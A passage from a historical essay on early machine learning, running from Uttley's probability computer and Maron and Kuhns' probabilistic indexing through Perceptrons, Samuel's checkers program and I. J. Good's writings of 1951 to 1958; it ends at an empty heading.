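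At least one of the machines that Uttley's group built seems to have learned something less trivial than the bell. In a recollection on the Cyberneticzoo page *1958 – Conditional Probability Computer / Trolley*, Uttley's colleague Alex Andrew describes a well-known experiment with a cardboard bird that had a long neck at one end and a short tail at the other. Live birds ignored it when it passed overhead with the long end in front, but were alarmed when it moved the other way and looked like a short-necked bird of prey. The birds are usually thought not to have needed to learn this distinction. Andrew was "fairly sure" that the group passed such shapes over a square panel of photocells and that the computer learned to tell predator from friend. The outline is the same in both directions, so the machine must have used the order in which the shadow reached the cells.

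The design does not scale well. Five inputs have 31 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, and each combination needs its own counter. Worse, most of the counters would stay near zero however long the machine ran. If a combination has occurred only once, with food, the estimated probability of food is 1, and if it has never occurred, the estimate is 0/0. Good's 1953 method deals with this kind of sparse record, though it would not by itself have shown which unseen combinations to expect. An animal meets a new combination of sights and sounds at nearly every moment, so a theory of the nervous system must treat rare combinations as normal.

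### Probabilistic indexing

The same problem is easier to study in a library, because somebody can check whether the document was the right one. M. E. Maron and J. L. Kuhns worked for the electronics company Ramo-Wooldridge in Los Angeles. Their article in the *Journal of the Association for Computing Machinery*, *On Relevance, Probabilistic Indexing and Information Retrieval* (Maron and Kuhns, 1960), describes how a computer could give each document a "relevance number", a measure of the probability that it will satisfy the request. Maron (2008) recalls in *An Historical Note on the Origins of Probabilistic Indexing* that they wanted to replace two-valued thinking about retrieval with probability. Thompson (2008), in *Looking back*, calls the article the first to take a probabilistic approach to retrieval, and perhaps the first on ranked results. Good had independently suggested the same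 general idea in a 1958 report for IBM, but he acknowledged that Maron and Kuhns worked it out in more detail.

Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959) give the reasoning and the experiments at length in an earlier technical report, *Probabilistic Indexing*. They argue that meaning is a harder problem for libraries than size, even though some collections were doubling every 12 years. In an ordinary system, an indexer decides whether each term applies to a document, and the search returns the documents whose terms match the request. But any term can stand for several subjects, and most subjects go by several terms. Joining terms with "and" excludes more of both the irrelevant and the relevant documents, while joining them with "or" includes more of both. Either way, the results are in no particular order.

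Their remedy came from Shannon. They compared the documents to messages, the indexer to a noisy channel, and the index terms to whatever comes out at the far end. The searcher, like an ideal receiver, should work back from the terms to the document. For a request with a single term this means ranking the documents by

P(document) × *w*

where P(document) is how often people want that document, and *w* is the weight of the term for it. The indexer chooses the weight as an estimate of the probability that someone who wanted the document would ask for it by that term. It might seem simpler to estimate the reverse, the probability that someone who uses the term wants the document, since that is the answer the library is after. Maron and colleagues had two reasons not to. A request can combine terms in any number of ways, and only the weights can be combined to match. They also expected indexers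 to judge the weights more reliably, because these vary over a wider range from term to term.

P(document) has to start as a guess and improve with use. The proposed method treats the guess as if it came from imaginary earlier requests. Suppose the library starts a document at 1% and gives that guess the weight of 100 requests, one of which was for the document. If 5 of the next 100 real requests are for it, the new estimate is 6 in 200, or 3%. A document that nobody has yet requested keeps a small, nonzero probability.

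### The test at Ramo-Wooldridge

The experimental library consisted of 110 short articles on the physical sciences from the weekly *Science News Letter*. The team picked out 577 keywords, sorted them into 47 categories such as "Engines" and "Weather", and used the categories as index terms. An indexer then reread every article and weighted its terms from 8/8, for a specific term that covered a major subject, to 1/8, for one that was barely relevant.

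For the test they chose 34 articles at random and wrote 40 questions that those articles answered. Five technical employees of the company turned the questions into requests. A question about turbojet engines for commercial air travel became a request for "Transportation" and either "Aerodynamics and Aviation" or "Engines". If an article had weights of 6/8, 4/8 and 6/8 for these three terms, the combined weight for the last two would be 0.5 + 0.75 − (0.5 × 0.75), or 0.875. Multiplying that by 0.75 for "Transportation" gives 0.66 for the whole request. In the test, the program ranked the right article second for this request.

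The search found the right article for 27 of the 40 requests. To find some of the other 13, the team had the computer widen each request by adding, for every term in it, the term most closely associated with it in the library's index. They tried three measures of association, and with the best one the search found 33 of the 40 articles. The results below use that measure. The relevance numbers are scaled so that the top document on each list scores 1.

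| Search | Documents retrieved | Right articles among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 379 | 27 |
| Original requests, relevance number above 0.5 | 225 | 25 |
| Widened requests | 661 | 33 |
| Widened requests, relevance number above 0.5 | 446 | 32 |

Maron and colleagues also calculated that ranking shortened the search. Someone going down the ranked lists until the right article appeared would read 181 documents over the 40 requests, compared with 235 if the lists were in random order. In a separate check, people read and rated 69 of the retrieved documents. The average relevance number was 0.81 for documents they judged very relevant and fell steadily to 0.18 for those they judged irrelevant.

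This is respectable evidence that weighted terms put better documents nearer the top, but weaker evidence for the theory as a whole. The main tests gave every document the same initial probability, so the ranking depended entirely on the indexer's weights, and the part of Bayes' theorem that uses a document's popularity was not properly tested. The questions came from articles already in the library, which made the test easier than real use. The library was also so small that the documents returned by a widened request, about 16 on average, made up 15% of it. However, the team calculated that picking the same number at random would have found as many of the missing articles less than once in a thousand tries. Of the seven articles still missing, they blamed poor indexing for three and badly worded requests for three more.

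### A search with two terms

Most requests contain more than one term, and the simplest way to combine the terms' contributions is to add the logarithms. Suppose a library has kept a record of 10,000 successful requests, and D is an article on chess-playing programs.

| | All requests | Requests for D |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 100 |
| Used "chess" | 500 | 80 |
| Used "computer" | 1,000 | 40 |

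D's prior probability is 1%, and log₂ 0.01 is −6.64. "Chess" occurs in 80% of the requests for D and 5% of all requests, a factor of 16, so it contributes 4 bits. "Computer" occurs in 40% and 10%, a factor of 4, and contributes 2 bits. For a customer who uses both,

log₂ P(D | chess and computer) = −6.64 + 4 + 2 = −0.64

which is a probability of 64%.

Good's calculation requires the terms to be independent both among all requests and among the requests for D. If they are, both words appear in 5% of 1,000 requests, or 50, and in 80% of 40 requests for D, or 32. So 32 of the 50 requests containing both words are for D, which is 64%.

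But computer chess is a popular subject. Suppose that 200 customers used both words, and 32 of them wanted D. The true probability is then 32/200, or 16%, so the sum overstates it fourfold. Of the 500 people who asked for "chess", 80 wanted D, which is also 16%. The word "computer" made no difference, because 40% of the chess requests contained it whether or not the customer wanted D. The formula added 2 bits for "computer" that "chess" had already supplied. If it had added 3 bits, the sum would have come to an impossible 128%.

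An error of this kind does not change how the documents are ranked, because the 200 requests are the same for every document and so each probability is too high by the same factor. The error does matter if the library wants to stop searching once it is 95% sure of having found the right document.

Dependence among the requests for a single document is more damaging. Let E be another article, also wanted 100 times, whose readers always use both words or neither, and use both 50 times. The sum counts this as 50% of 50%, or 25 requests out of the 200, and ranks E below D, although 50 of the 200 customers wanted E and only 32 wanted D.

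Maron and colleagues knew that their terms were not independent ("in fact they are not") but multiplied the weights anyway, as an estimate. They also tried assuming that two terms overlap as much as possible, since most of the pairs that people used in requests were positively associated in the index, but the results were worse. They suggested that terms may be strongly associated across a whole library and still be nearly independent among the people who want one particular document. If so, this simple rule is better at ranking documents than at estimating probabilities, which may be why it did so well. Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge soon studied the same way of combining evidence in learning machines.

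An exact answer needs a correction for each pair of terms and for each group of three or more. In the example, the correction for the pair is −2 bits. A vocabulary of 1,000 terms has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and no library has enough requests to estimate a correction for each one.

### Clumps

One way to reduce the numbers is to group related words and gather statistics for the groups. The Cambridge Language Research Unit, which Margaret Masterman had founded in the mid-1950s, became interested in grouping words through its work on machine translation. Its researchers thought a thesaurus would help a machine choose between the senses of a word, and wanted to find out whether a computer could produce one. Ordinary classification methods were unsuitable because they put each item in a single class, while a word with several senses belongs in several.

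Frederick Parker-Rhodes, who had trained as a biologist, and Roger Needham, a young computer scientist, called their groups "clumps" and considered several definitions. In the basic one, each member must have stronger links to the rest of the clump than to everything outside it, and each non-member must have stronger links to the other non-members than to the clump. According to Good, Needham started with a square table showing how often each pair of index terms occurs together.

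The procedure for finding a clump starts by dividing the words into two groups at random. It then adds up each word's links to both groups, moves any word with more links to the other group, and repeats until no word moves. Suppose "chess" and "opening" share 8 documents, and "church" and "priest" share 9. "Bishop" shares 5 with "chess", 4 with "opening", 6 with "church" and 5 with "priest", and the other pairs share none. If "bishop" starts with the chess words, it has 9 links to its own group and 11 to the other, so it moves. Every word then has more links to its own group than to the other, so the process stops.

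The procedure is certain to stop eventually, because each move increases the number of links within the two sides. But it may stop at a useless division, since leaving all five words on one side also passes the test. Putting "bishop" with the church is reasonable, but anyone looking up chess would then miss the word. A test based on where most of a word's links lie will always tend to do this to words with two senses. The Cambridge researchers wanted clumps that could overlap, so they had to look for many clumps from different starting points, or relax the test.

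Their colleague Karen Spärck Jones started with dictionaries instead of documents. She collected small sets of words that can replace one another in at least one sentence, and grouped the sets by the words they shared. Her method would put "opening" with "start" and "beginning", whereas counting the documents that words share puts it with "chess". Her kind of group is probably more useful for translation, while Needham's is probably more useful for a librarian's work.

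In 1961 there was little evidence that either kind improved retrieval. Maron had shown, by widening requests, that associated terms can recover documents that the original requests missed, but he used pairs of terms, not clumps, and a library of only 110 articles. The Cambridge group could judge a clump mainly by whether it looked sensible, and Spärck Jones did not run large retrieval tests of automatic word groups until later in the decade. Good thought the subject was still in its infancy and "as much an experimental science as a theory", so he preferred to call it botryology, from the Greek for a bunch of grapes.

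## 1957 to 1961: perceptrons, learning programs and their critics

In Maron's indexing and Needham's clumping, the things to count were words. A machine that looks at a picture or plays a game has no such ready-made units, so something has to pick out the features that matter. By the late 1950s researchers disagreed about how to do this. Some wanted to start with a large, mostly random net of artificial neurons and let experience organize it. Others thought a programmer had to supply much more of the structure.

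### Teddington, November 1958

Both camps spoke at a four-day symposium, "Mechanisation of Thought Processes", at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where Uttley worked. The proceedings (1959) open with a paper on heuristic programming by Minsky, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had written his doctoral thesis on nerve nets. His colleague John McCarthy proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. Bar-Hillel replied that McCarthy's paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which Good had recently proposed. McCulloch, Uttley and Rosenblatt all spoke about nets.

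The speakers disagreed about how soon anything useful would come of this. According to Time's *Machines with Experience*, Minsky thought that people made the problem harder by revering human intelligence, and that simple machines could already do things that would count as intelligent in a person. Stanley Gill, of the computer manufacturer Ferranti, imagined a machine that watched surgeons or air traffic controllers until it reached their level, took over, and then kept improving until it far surpassed them. Good reached a similar conclusion, but his machine improves on itself by designing a better one rather than through practice. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine could in principle do whatever a person can, but he doubted that within the next two or three decades one would be able to search a mass of literature and extract the relevant information.

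Rosenblatt seems to have had an awkward time at the symposium. A few weeks later Good passed on a report from two people at IBM that Rosenblatt had said there that his new mathematics superseded his old, and that the new work was also incorrect. The report is second-hand, but it explains why Good thought the Perceptron would have to be judged by its experiments, which he had not yet seen properly reported.

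### How a Perceptron learns

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. The basic Perceptron has three kinds of units. The sensory units, or S-units, are a grid of points that are each on or off, like a crude retina. Each association unit, or A-unit, receives signals from a few S-units chosen at random, some excitatory and some inhibitory, and fires if the total reaches its threshold. A response unit, or R-unit, adds up the weights of its connections from the firing A-units, and its output depends on whether the sum is positive or negative.

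The wiring from S-units to A-units is fixed, and only the weights from the A-units to the R-unit change. Rosenblatt tried several rules for changing them, and the most successful one acts only after a mistake. It adds a fixed amount to the weight of every A-unit that was firing if the sum should have been positive, and subtracts the same amount from those weights if it should have been negative.

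Suppose a square makes units A1 and A2 fire, and a circle makes A2 and A3 fire. The sum should be positive for a square and negative for a circle, and a sum of zero counts as a mistake. The weights start at −2, 1 and −2, and each correction changes them by 1.

| Shown | Sum of active weights | Result | Weights of A1, A2, A3 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −2 + 1 = −1 | Wrong | −1, 2, −2 |
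| Circle | 2 − 2 = 0 | Wrong | −1, 1, −3 |
| Square | −1 + 1 = 0 | Wrong | 0, 2, −3 |
| Circle | 2 − 3 = −1 | Right | 0, 2, −3 |
| Square | 0 + 2 = 2 | Right | 0, 2, −3 |

The first correction makes the answer for the square right but the answer for the circle wrong, because A2 responds to both. After two more corrections, most of the difference lies in A1 and A3, the units that distinguish the shapes. The machine will also classify a new square correctly if it fires much the same A-units as the old one. A square in another corner of the grid may fire quite different units, in which case the training is of little use.

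### What the early machines recognized

The first Perceptrons were programs on an IBM 704. At a press demonstration in July 1958, the 704 learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt (1958) had encouraged such expectations in his laboratory's newsletter that summer, announcing the coming birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

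Telling left from right is one of the easiest visual tasks. A random A-unit with most of its excitatory inputs on the left will tend to fire for cards marked on the left, and a large net has many such units. Success at this task shows that the rule works, but is little evidence of how it would do on harder problems.

The laboratory then built the Mark I, a machine with a grid of 20 by 20 photocells, 512 A-units and 8 R-units. Small electric motors turned variable resistors to change the weights. It learned to distinguish simple shapes and to name printed capital letters. Five R-units are enough for the whole alphabet, since five on-off answers allow 32 combinations. Letters in a standard position are a much more limited test than ordinary handwriting, in which size, slant and position all vary.

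In *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler judged that random machines identified patterns rather poorly. They made an exception for Lawrence Roberts's modified Perceptron, but thought that Roberts had made it essentially nonrandom. They thought little better of programs whose designers had fixed every test in advance, because each new class of patterns needed another special addition. Their own program took small pieces of the pictures it was given, tried them as features, kept those that helped and replaced the rest. Randomness could therefore be useful as a source of features to try, if the program then selected among them.

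### What Rosenblatt proved

The mathematics had improved by the time Rosenblatt (1962) published *Principles of Neurodynamics*, which set out Perceptron theory in full. Rosenblatt (1961) had issued an earlier version as a laboratory report. The book's best-known result is that if any set of weights will sort a given collection of stimuli correctly, the correction rule will find such a set after a finite number of mistakes, as long as every stimulus keeps coming back.

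The mathematician Albert Novikoff published a tighter proof in 1962, as Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron* notes. In his proof, the weights are the coordinates of an arrow. Each stimulus is also an arrow, with a coordinate of 1 for every A-unit that fires and 0 for the rest. Reversing the signs for the stimuli that should give a negative sum means that every sum should be positive. Let *u* be an arrow of length 1 that sorts everything correctly, *m* the smallest sum it gives, and *L* the length of the longest stimulus.

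Each correction adds a stimulus to the weights, so it moves them at least *m* further in the direction of *u*. But a correction happens only when the current sum is zero or negative, and it then adds at most *L*² to the square of the arrow's length. If the weights start at zero, then after *k* corrections they have moved at least *km* in the direction of *u*, while their total length is at most *L*√*k*. No arrow can reach further in one direction than its own length, so

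*km* ≤ *L*√*k*, and therefore *k* ≤ *L*²/*m*².

For the square and circle above, *L*² is 2 and *m*² is 1/2, so four corrections are always enough, and starting from zero takes only two.

The theorem applies only if suitable weights exist, and sometimes none do. Suppose a unit must fire when exactly one of two lights is on. With weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*, each light alone must be enough, so *a* and *b* are both at least *t*. The unit must not fire when both lights are off, so *t* is above zero. But then *a* + *b* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the unit also fires when both lights are on, and no amount of training can prevent this. Adding an A-unit that fires only when both lights are on, and giving it a large negative weight, solves the problem.

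Rosenblatt also proved that some Perceptron can sort the possible pictures on a grid into any two classes, but he did not show that a machine of practical size would be enough. One way to guarantee success is to have a separate A-unit for every possible picture, but a grid of 400 on-off points has about 10¹²⁰ possible pictures. A builder needs to know whether a randomly wired machine of reasonable size is likely to contain the A-units that a problem needs. A distinction may depend on one particular group of three points, and the Mark I had only 512 A-units for the 10.6 million such groups on its grid. Many problems are easier because any of a large number of features will do, but a builder cannot tell from either theorem which kind of problem he has.

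### Pandemonium

Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, presented a design at Teddington that is hard to assign to either camp. He described it as a crowd of demons, which are simple routines that work independently of one another. Demons at the lowest level store the input. Those at the next level look for features in it, such as a horizontal bar in a printed letter. Above them, each possible answer has its own demon, which adds up the features with suitable weights and "shouts" more loudly the better they fit. A final demon picks the answer whose demon shouts loudest.

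Suppose the demon for A gives a weight of 3 to a crossbar and 2 to a pair of slanting lines, and the demon for H gives 3 to a crossbar and 2 to a pair of upright lines. A neatly written A scores 5 from the demon for A and 3 from the demon for H. If the writer draws the sides nearly upright, the feature demons for slanting and upright lines may both respond weakly, and the margin shrinks without the system failing.

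The program learns in two ways. It can adjust the weights a little at a time and keep the changes that improve its answers. It can also replace feature demons that contribute little with altered copies or combinations of useful ones. Selfridge was testing the scheme on Morse code sent by hand, in which the lengths of dots and dashes vary from one operator to another and even within a message.

In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) gave two reasons for having the routines work in parallel. Parallel processing is often an easier and more natural way to handle data, and a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another immediately. He claimed only that his model, on paper, lacked the built-in inflexibility of many earlier proposals, not that it could learn to type just from hearing speech. Like the Perceptron, the model used weighted sums,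 but it did not use fixed random features. Selfridge's later criticism of random nets was therefore not a criticism of parallel machines.

### Samuel's checkers program

The best demonstration of learning in this period came from an ordinary computer. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, chose checkers because the rules are simple but nobody could work the game out completely. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. His program looked a few moves ahead, gave each position it reached a score, and assumed that each side would choose whatever was best for itself. The score was a weighted sum,

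score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

in which each *x* measures some feature of the position, such as control of the center or freedom to move, and each *w* is a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time.

The program learned from its own search. Suppose that the formula gives the present position a score of 5, but the best line of play leads in three moves to a position that scores 9. The second score is probably more reliable because it takes account of those three moves, so the first was too low. Features that were favorable in the present position presumably deserved more weight. The program recorded how well the sign of each feature agreed with the sign of such errors, and set the weights accordingly. A feature that repeatedly agreed least went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it.

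If all the weights were zero, the two scores would always agree and the program would have nothing to correct, though it would play terribly. Samuel prevented this by giving the difference in pieces a weight that learning could not change. This gave the program a little human knowledge about the purpose of the game, which constrained the other weights.

Samuel also tried rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores from its searches. If a three-move search ends in a position already searched three moves deep, the stored score in effect extends the search to six moves. With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played openings well and recognized many won and lost endings, but its middle game improved little. He rated it a better-than-average novice. The version that adjusted its weights became a better-than-average player after 28 games against a copy of itself.

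Samuel concluded that a program can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. He was not an expert at checkers, so this was not a very high standard, but it refuted the idea that a computer cannot surpass its programmer because it does only what it is told. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, in a single game, though Nealey won a later match. The program's main limitation was that it could only choose among features Samuel gave it and could not invent its own.

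### The Logic Theorist

Heuristic programming had started with the Logic Theorist, a program that hardly learned at all. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote it in 1956 at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic.

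One way to find a proof is to generate everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem appears. Newell and his colleagues called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce all the books in the British Museum. It will find any proof that exists, but it is too slow to be practical. The Logic Theorist instead worked backward from the theorem. To prove B, for example, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A.

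Its simplest method was substitution. One early theorem in the book is that if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p* is true. One of the axioms is that "*p* or *p*" implies *p*. Replacing *p* with not-*p* in the axiom gives the result that "not-*p* or not-*p*" implies not-*p*. In this system "*p* implies not-*p*" is another way to write "not-*p* or not-*p*", so the proof is complete. To avoid trying axioms at random, the program had to detect that this one had a similar shape to the theorem.

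The team gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order, and it proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, while a few took as long as 45 minutes. For each theorem, the program could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. One of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's.

The 38 proofs show that rules of thumb can make a vast search manageable, but not that they were the best way to prove these theorems. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the IBM 704 that used a systematic procedure to prove all of the book's theorems of this kind, more than 200, in under three minutes of computing, excluding input and output. Newell and Simon could answer that they were studying how people solve problems, and that most problems have no procedure like Wang's.

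### The case against random nets

Minsky and Selfridge made their case in "Learning in Random Nets", a paper for a 1960 London symposium on information theory, published in 1961. They argued that a random net's success on small problems gave no reason to expect success on large ones, because the size of the net and the number of trials might grow far too quickly. They did not deny that such a net could learn something.

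One problem is that improving a machine by small steps depends on slightly better settings giving slightly better performance. If a lock with four dials of ten digits each clicked whenever a dial reached the right digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries. An ordinary lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, so the thief may need 10,000. Most small changes to such a system make no difference, and a few make a very large one. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. He thought that many interesting problems were like this, and that a net that learned by small adjustments would therefore mostly wander without improving.

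Their other contribution was constructive. Suppose that a machine has a set of features and knows how often each one occurs in each class. If the features occur independently within each class, the best guess is the class *j* with the largest value of

P(*j*) × (product of *pᵢⱼ* for features present) × (product of 1 − *pᵢⱼ* for features absent)

where *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of feature *i* in class *j*. This is the same assumption that Maron and Kuhns had found useful for library requests, but here a missing feature also counts as evidence.

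As an example, suppose a machine has to tell O from X, and the two letters are equally common.

| Feature | Probability in O | Probability in X |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed area | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lines that cross | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A sloppy letter has an enclosed area and no crossing. The enclosed area multiplies the odds on O by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the lack of a crossing multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds are 36 to 1. In base-2 logarithms, the calculation adds a constant to the weights of the features that are present. The weight is 6.34 for an enclosed area and −4 for a crossing, and the constant is −1.17. This letter has only the enclosed area, so the evidence for O is 6.34 − 1.17 = 5.17 bits.

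But a Perceptron's R-unit also computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Minsky and Seymour Papert make the connection explicit in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, where they note that the Minsky and Selfridge procedure is a linear separation. The critics and the net builders had arrived at the same device, though the critics set its weights by counting and the net builders by correcting mistakes. Neither version could solve the problem with two lights without the extra feature. Each light is on in half the cases where the unit should fire and in half the cases where it should not, so its weight of evidence is zero.

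The dispute was about where the features come from. Minsky and Selfridge thought random wiring was unlikely to supply the right ones for a hard problem. They had a good argument against extrapolating from the early experiments, but they had not proved that every large net must fail, least of all one that started with some structure.

### Minsky's program for the field

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) set an agenda for heuristic programming by dividing its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Minsky admitted that there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence on which to base this division. He began with search because a computer that does not know how to solve a problem can still search through possible solutions. The search is usually enormous, so the computer also needs pattern recognition, which lets it use only methods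 suited to the kind of problem it faces, and learning, which lets it apply what worked on similar problems before.

Planning could reduce the search the most. If a solution takes 20 steps with 10 choices at each, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. A plan that identifies three correct intermediate goals, 5 steps apart, reduces this to four searches of 10⁵ sequences each, or 400,000 in all. Induction was the item on the list furthest from being achieved, because a machine would have to build a general model of its surroundings, including situations it had not met.

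Minsky also named the credit-assignment problem, which affects both nets and programs. A game of checkers involves many decisions but ends in a single win or loss, and the machine has to work out which decisions deserve credit for the result. Samuel had partly avoided the problem by correcting the scores during the game instead of at the end. Rosenblatt's correction rule avoided it by changing only one layer of weights, so it was always clear which weights were responsible for an error.

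### The net builders' reply

Rosenblatt thought critics were applying the wrong test. A Perceptron, he wrote in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, is "first and foremost a brain model" and not an invention for recognizing patterns. Its purpose was to show what physical conditions allow psychological properties to emerge. He accepted that it left out a lot of biology, but thought its great merit was that people could analyze it. Inventors were welcome to use the principles wherever they helped.

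This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Mark I was a poor reading machine, but it is hard to reconcile with the newsletter of 1958. It also invites a comparison with real brains that did not entirely favor the Perceptron, whose units were simple on-off devices like those of McCulloch and Pitts. E. R. Lewis, an engineer who built electronic models of neurons, listed some of what such units leave out in Garvey's *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963* (1963), a volume for the Office of Naval Research. The omissions included slow rhythmic changes in voltage and synapses whose effect grows or shrinks over a series of pulses.

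Rosenblatt's better reply to the charge that his nets lacked structure was that he did not intend to stop with the simplest one. He acknowledged in his book that a simple Perceptron may need to be very large and take very long to train, may generalize badly, and has trouble picking out one object in a complicated scene. Much of the rest of the book deals with nets with connections among the A-units, or from later layers back to earlier ones. For most of these, he had no guarantee of learning comparable to his theorem about the simple kind.

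### Money and institutions by 1962

The American armed forces paid for much of the work on both sides. According to Kube-Dojo, the Office of Naval Research had supported the Perceptron since July 1957. Rosenblatt now had a research program at Cornell University as well as links with the laboratory in Buffalo. Bernard Widrow at Stanford University and a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute were also building nets that learned. Support continued after the criticism of 1960 and 1961. In November 1963 the Navy sponsored a small symposium on self-organizing systems at the California Institute of Technology, with organizers from Ford, Northrop and other companies. Garvey says the symposium deliberately favored uncommon approaches at an early stage, and calls the field a "new discipline".

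Heuristic programming had fewer people building special hardware but firmer institutional support. Newell and Simon, at Carnegie, had access to RAND's computers and funding from the Air Force. IBM employed Samuel, and Minsky and McCarthy had started an artificial intelligence project at MIT in 1958. McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962. That October the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office soon funded work at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford on a scale that no builder of neural nets could match. But its largest early grant, to MIT's Project MAC, began in July 1963, three months after the date on Good's first draft.

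## 1951 to 1964: Good's earlier statements, lectures and drafts

By April 1963 Good had been writing for twelve years about machines that might outthink people, in a book review, a lecture to philosophers, a lecture at IBM and an essay in an anthology. These texts contain much of what readers now remember from the 1965 paper, including the intelligence explosion. His theory of memory, which takes up far more of the paper, first appears by name in the title of the 1963 draft.

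### A review of a book on calculating machines

In the 1965 paper, Good cites three earlier publications for the idea of an intelligence explosion, all his own. The oldest is a review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a short book based on Douglas Hartree's lectures at the University of Illinois. Most of the review is technical. Hartree predicted, for example, that decimal numbers would replace binary ones in general-purpose computers. Good thought binary would remain more convenient for machines that did logic, pure mathematics or "the analysis of the nervous system".

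Hartree had an open mind on whether machines would ever think for themselves, a question he called "exciting". Good took thinking for themselves to mean handling symbols in a way that was unpredictable but still useful. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, argued that if future machines could do this, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently. They lacked only a suitable program, which would need some randomness. An operator could supply this by putting random numbers in the store.

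Good agreed that the question was exciting, because a machine that was nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He thought a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior when it could program itself. He then dropped the subject, remarking that such speculations would not have suited such a matter-of-fact book.

In the review, Good named a point at which a machine overtakes a person. He did not claim that the machine would go on to produce a better one, or that progress would speed up afterward, so the review does not describe an intelligence explosion. Readers could easily infer one, since a machine that writes its own programs might use each improved program to write the next, but they have to make that inference themselves. The review is good evidence that Good was thinking about superhuman machines by 1951, but only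 weak evidence that he already had the argument he later cited it for.

### Could a machine make a judgment?

Hartree had reluctantly used the word "judgment" for a computer's choice between two courses of action. Good objected in the review that even some electric desk calculators make decisions when they divide, and said he could not see clearly how a judgment differed from a conditional selection. He returned to the problem in January 1958, when he lectured to the British Society for the History of Science's group for philosophers. The magazine *Computers and Automation* printed the lecture a year later as "Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?"

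Good used "probability judgment" to mean a statement that one thing is more credible than another, such as "I believe in rain tomorrow, given these clouds, more strongly than I believe in snow". Such a statement need not involve numbers. A computer can take in a collection of these statements, apply the axioms of probability and print out others that follow from them. Good did not count this as judging, because the conclusions were already implicit in the input. If the programmer adds exact rules for forming new judgments, the results follow from those rules, so the machine is still only deducing. Good concluded that a machine would need imprecise instructions to make judgments, and asked how anyone could give it such instructions.

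He answered by imagining a net of artificial neurons, connected partly at random, that a teacher trains on simple problems. When the net gets one right, the teacher might pour a chemical over it that permanently lowers the thresholds of the neurons that have just fired. An antidote, used as punishment, raises them. If the net still performs badly after several fresh starts, its designers classify it as delinquent and change something, such as the number of neurons or the proportion of inhibitory connections. Eventually they may find a net that judges well. Good thought it was fair to call the judgments the net's own because nobody would know how it made them.

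This criterion is odd because it depends on observers' ignorance. A machine would stop making judgments once somebody worked out how it made them, even though nothing inside it had changed. But the criterion does show that Good expected useful thinking machines to be partly opaque to their builders. He also suggested that such a machine might be a hybrid, with an ordinary computer attached to the random net. He guessed that partly random nets would have "very striking successes" within twenty years, but was not sure that anyone would build a really good chess machine in that time.

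### The verdict on Rosenblatt

Good gave his IBM lecture on December 17, 1958, at the invitation of the company's Machine Organization Department in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM issued the text the following June. By then Good had left Government Communications Headquarters for the Admiralty Research Laboratory. MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, dates the move to 1959, and the title page of the IBM text lists his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service.

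The lecture included an unflattering assessment of the Perceptron. Good saw no point in quoting Rosenblatt's theorems precisely, because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn them all. The only experimental result he knew of beyond telling left from right was "a rumour" that a Perceptron could distinguish squares from circles. Good then listed Rosenblatt's main contributions so far, beginning with a good name and the publicity it had attracted, which had stimulated interest and a grant of $100,000. He also credited Rosenblatt with a lot of thought about inhibition, although it had lost most of its relevance in the latest design. He pointed out that Rosenblatt was a psychologist, and credited him with drawing attention to a subject that needed mathematicians.

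Good still thought Rosenblatt was right to look for theorems. If researchers had to settle everything by simulation, they could need an enormous number of experiments, and a few correct results would greatly reduce that number. He also supported the programmers who were mechanizing logic, geometry and chess, and mentioned a third possibility, simulating an animal with very few neurons. He said he was "rather shaken by the idea of a large steel lobster" wandering about the county where IBM had its laboratory. But if twenty neurons were enough for a lobster, somebody might add more and produce one that could learn.

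### Punched cards and random wiring

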